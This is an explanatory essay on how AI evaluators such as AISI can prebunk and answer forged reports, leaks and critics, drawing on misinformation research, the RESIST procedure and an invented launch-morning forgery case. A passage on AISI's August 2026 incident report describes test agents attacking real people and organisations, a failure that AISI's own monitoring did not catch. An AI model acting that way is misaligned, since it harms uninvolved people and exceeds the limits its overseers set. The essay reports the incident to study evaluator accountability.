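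A good correction also explains what really happened. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a 2025 review, people often keep a false explanation if nobody offers them another one. For example, readers told only that "the memo is fake" are left wondering what the real result was. A better correction would be "The model passed nine runs, and someone changed the nine to a two."

### The YouTube experiment

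Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about common persuasion tricks and ran two of them as YouTube advertisements, one on emotional language and the other on false choices. About 967,000 Americans watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a headline and asked which trick, if any, it used. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps people awake for four hours or does nothing. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen a video.

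Viewers recognised the tricks about 5% more often. The researchers also expressed the gap as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They measured an h of 0.09, just below the 0.10 they had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. If half of the people who had not seen a video answered correctly, an h of 0.09 means that about 54.5% of the viewers did, so the video would have helped about one viewer in 22. At five cents a view, each extra correct answer would cost a little over a dollar.

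Every headline in the YouTube test contained a trick, so viewers could also have scored better just by becoming more suspicious. The researchers' six laboratory experiments, with 6,464 participants, included neutral posts as well, and the videos mostly helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

### Doubting true reports

Suppose a reader sees ten false headlines and ten true ones, and rejects six of the false and three of the true. After a lesson on misinformation, the reader rejects eight of the false and five of the true. The reader judged 13 of the 20 headlines correctly both times, but a test that used only false headlines would make the lesson look like a success.

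Two recent analyses disagree about whether prebunking improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved judgement without making people more suspicious. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that people judged no better and were more inclined to call things false. The second analysis covered a wider mix of lessons, including one in which people wrote letters to their elders, which may explain part of the difference. Two of Simchon's co-authors had also helped to make the YouTube videos. That doesn't make their analysis wrong,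 but critics of AI evaluators ask about ties of this kind.

Other ways of countering false claims can also make people doubt true ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the United States and Poland, most of these lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong, the effects were mostly too small to detect. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both effects had gone.

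General suspicion would be especially harmful to an evaluator, because nearly all the reports under its name are real. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 reports people see under AISI's name are forgeries, and a campaign makes people reject an extra tenth of these reports, real and forged alike. They would reject two more forgeries and 98 more genuine reports. People already lean towards doubt, according to *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), a review of experiments on how people judge news.

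A lesson on persuasion may do less harm if it includes a one-sentence reminder that a persuasive claim can still be true. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, gave some of their 749 American participants a lesson on 13 kinds of persuasion, such as appeals to fear, with this reminder. These participants' judgement did not improve significantly overall, but it did improve on unfamiliar claims, and their belief in true claims stayed the same. When the researchers gave the lesson without the reminder to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it became worse at telling true claims from false ones because it accepted fewer of the true ones.

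### What to explain in advance

The effects of prebunking also fade. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 participants. A written message about climate science still had some effect after 29 days, but the effect of a game was no longer significant after nine days. In one experiment, 78% of a video's effect remained after 29 days, yet according to the paper's discussion, video effects lost significance within two weeks. A reminder video after nine days preserved the whole effect.

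Larger campaigns have produced modest results. Google and its partners reached more than 120 million YouTube users with inoculation videos before the European elections of 2024. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) later tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over and found small improvements. Whether such videos change what people share is still unclear. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) found no change in sharing on Twitter, but only about 7.5% of the targeted accounts could have seen the video.

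Evaluators can also learn from an experiment about elections. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) told some Americans how officials keep elections secure and warned them to expect false claims. Of this group, 75.4% said that Joe Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 71.8% of people who read something unrelated. Other participants read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected claims of fraud. Among Republicans, this worked better than the security facts. After reading it, 43.8% of them accepted Biden's victory, compared with 38.5% after the security facts and 32.5% after the unrelated text.

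In a later experiment, the researchers gave some people the facts without the warning. Only this group became significantly more confident in elections, although the difference between the versions with and without the warning could be due to chance. The warning did help people tell true statements about fraud from false ones.

AISI could apply this by explaining, shortly before a big release, how it tests models and where it publishes results. The explanation would need to be mostly facts, with little about enemies. If a forgery then appeared, the most persuasive person to expose it would be someone who would want it to be true, such as a prominent critic of the company whose model the forgery was meant to discredit.

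### The RESIST procedure

The British government has used a procedure called RESIST since 2018 to help its press officers deal with false claims. Lund University's James Pamment, in *RESIST 3*, the current version, divides the work into six steps:

1. **Recognise.** Look for fabricated material, false identities and coordinated accounts.
2. **Early warning.** List the likely false claims beforehand and watch for them.
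3. **Situational insight.** Write a short briefing on who is acting, how, with what content, how far it has spread and with what effect.
4. **Impact analysis.** Mark each conclusion as high, medium or low confidence, then decide how urgent the case is.
5. **Strategic communication.** Choose a response, which may be to correct the claim, to publish the facts without repeating it, or to stay silent.
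6. **Tracking effectiveness.** Measure how quickly the response came and whether it reached the right people.

The steps overlap in practice, and the second has to start long before anything happens.

### A forged report on launch morning

In this invented case, a company plans to release a model at 10 am London time. At 7.40 a PDF with AISI's logo appears on X. It says the model helped novices make a dangerous virus in nine out of ten trials, and that AISI had asked the company to delay the release. AISI had listed this risk a week earlier and authorised a duty officer to publish a first statement.

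By 7.50 the duty officer has split the checking between three people. The head of publications checks the file's signature and looks for the file among AISI's reports and drafts. The search has to include drafts because AISI could not honestly call a leaked draft a fake. The scientist who led the tests compares the figures with the logs, and the head of security looks for signs of a break-in.

Meanwhile the duty officer phones the company, AISI's parent department and CAISI on numbers they exchanged beforehand, since the forger might also be phoning people and posing as AISI. Reporters who cover AI already have the duty officer's number, so they can ask before they write. If the company's shares are moving, the duty officer should also call the financial regulator.

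At 8.05 AISI publishes two sentences: "AISI did not publish this document. We are checking its contents and will report again by 8.40." The head of publications has confirmed the first sentence, and the second gives reporters a reason to wait. The statement doesn't yet use the word "forged". AISI posts it on its own website and asks the NCSC to repeat it, in case the forger has taken over one of AISI's accounts, as someone once did with an SEC account.

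The internal briefing at 8.20 marks how sure AISI is of each point:

| Conclusion | Confidence | Say it in public? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not write the document | High | Yes |
| AISI ran no trial of this kind | High | Yes |
| New accounts are spreading it together | Medium | Only if a reporter asks, with the uncertainty |
| A rival company is behind it | Low | No |

At 8.40 AISI says that the document is a forgery and that it never ran the trial described. It adds that this denial is not a verdict on the model's safety. Without that sentence, the company could advertise the denial as evidence that the model is safe. If AISI's real findings were worrying, the denial would then mislead people in the opposite direction to the forgery.

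Silence would be better if hardly anyone had seen the PDF. Suppose 200 people have seen it and half of them believe it. A correction that persuades 80% of the believers helps 80 people. But if it also reaches 50,000 people who had never heard of the forgery and leaves 1% of them vaguely suspicious of AISI, it harms 500. If 100,000 people had seen the PDF, the correction would help 40,000 at the same rates. These numbers are illustrative, but Pamment also advises against intervening when a claim has limited circulation and little potential for harm.

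AISI would still write the statement, report the impersonation to X, and decide what would lead it to publish the statement, such as a call from a journalist. But if someone sends a forgery privately to a minister, AISI should answer that minister at once and in private, because few people have seen the forgery but the minister could block the release.

Afterwards, AISI can measure how many minutes passed between the first post and its own first statement, and check whether the outlets that repeated the forgery also carried the correction.

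### When the leak is real

Searching the drafts may show that the document is genuine and that an employee leaked it to expose wrongdoing. Checking a leak can endanger the person who leaked it. In 2017 The Intercept, an American news site, obtained a secret government report on Russian hacking of election systems and showed a copy to officials to confirm it. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out. Six people had printed it, and one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

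A journalist could protect a source by reading out a few figures instead of sending the document. But the evaluator could not then check the document for signs of forgery, which was also the problem with the retyped Niger letters. A trusted third party could examine the original and tell the evaluator only what it needs to know.

An evaluator can help by separating the people who check a document from those who investigate the leak. It should also avoid describing the suspected source in public. The OPCW did this when it stressed the minor roles of its dissenting inspectors. If the document reveals a real fault, the evaluator should deal with that first, whatever it thinks of the leak.

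### Errors and conflicts of interest

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, changed its rules after handling a mistake badly. Its 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis. In November 2009, an Indian government paper disputed alarming claims about the glaciers. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted its mistake in January 2010, two months after the climate emails appeared.

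The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for a review. The council reported in August 2010 that the IPCC's assessments had been successful overall, but it criticised the IPCC's slow response to errors and its lack of a conflict-of-interest policy.

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for handling claimed errors in its reports. The scientists responsible for a report must check the claim and publish a correction if one is needed. The procedure covers only mistakes they could have avoided with the information they had, so critics cannot use it to reopen a scientific disagreement. An AI evaluator could sort complaints in the same way. It would correct a wrong number in a table, but an objection to the choice of prompt is a disagreement and deserves only a reply.

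The conflict-of-interest policy requires authors and senior officials to declare interests that could impair their objectivity. A strong opinion is not a conflict unless the person stands to gain from it. Under this rule, worrying about AI would not by itself disqualify an evaluator's staff.

The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest declarations confidential. Evaluators should probably publish theirs, because their critics mainly object to ties they had to discover themselves. The IPCC's policy also focuses on current interests, so evaluators should explicitly include job offers. METR disclosed its assessor's job talks with Anthropic, but a stricter rule would have removed that person from the assessment.

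### AISI's account of its own failure

When AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in its tests had attacked real people and organisations, it included several embarrassing facts about its own conduct. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Some task instructions were misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, so it was general security monitoring that caught the problem.

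AISI told GitHub before publishing and worked with the company to notify the users whom the agents had contacted. It also planned an outside review by METR and said what it did not know, including whether the agents understood that their targets were real. Because AISI published all this itself, nobody could later present it as a secret.

The report is less convincing where AISI praises itself. It calls AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says AISI exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, but AISI had not designed the test to look for it. AISI also stresses that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, while dates later in the report show that the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI would have done better to state both facts in the same sentence, because a hostile reader who points out the gap could do it more harm than the admission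 would have.

### The case for restraint

An evaluator that accuses its critics of disinformation will seem to confirm what they say about it. Pachauri's "voodoo science" remark did the IPCC more harm once the glacier date turned out to be wrong. Most of METR's critics in autumn 2026 wrote under their own names, and some of their points were right. METR can say that it has never taken money from AI companies, and explain the free credits, without speculating about anyone's motives.

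Pamment tells officials not to treat opinions as misinformation and not to act as an "arbiter of truth". He adds that people who are willing to discuss or correct a false statement probably did not mean to mislead anyone. An evaluator can test a critic's good faith by sending them the relevant page and waiting for a reply. RESIST also allows for campaigns to damage the reputation of persistent deceivers. A testing body should leave those campaigns to others, because it needs people on every side to believe its results.

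Government requests to remove posts raise a further objection. During the riots of summer 2024, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology flagged posts to social media companies when it thought they broke the companies' rules. AISI is part of the same department. If officials there asked a company to remove a post attacking AISI, they would be using public power to protect their own institute from criticism, even if the post was false. The attacks on the Stanford researchers show that people can be targeted for such requests long after making them. AISI could report only accounts and documents that impersonate it, and publish a list of every request.

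If an evaluator answers only some false claims, some people will believe the ones it leaves unanswered. This is easier to accept when a claim is about the evaluator's motives than when it is about a test result that a government might act on that day.

### Current practice

Evaluators already follow some of this advice. AISI and METR have both reported their own failures. METR names its donors and has disclosed some of its staff's ties to AI companies, and Epoch AI corrected its mathematics test after an audit. There is less public evidence that evaluators have prepared for forgeries. AISI's incident report describes new controls on its tests, but no way for a journalist to check a suspicious document outside office hours. AISI may have arranged one privately, but it would help only the reporters who know about it.
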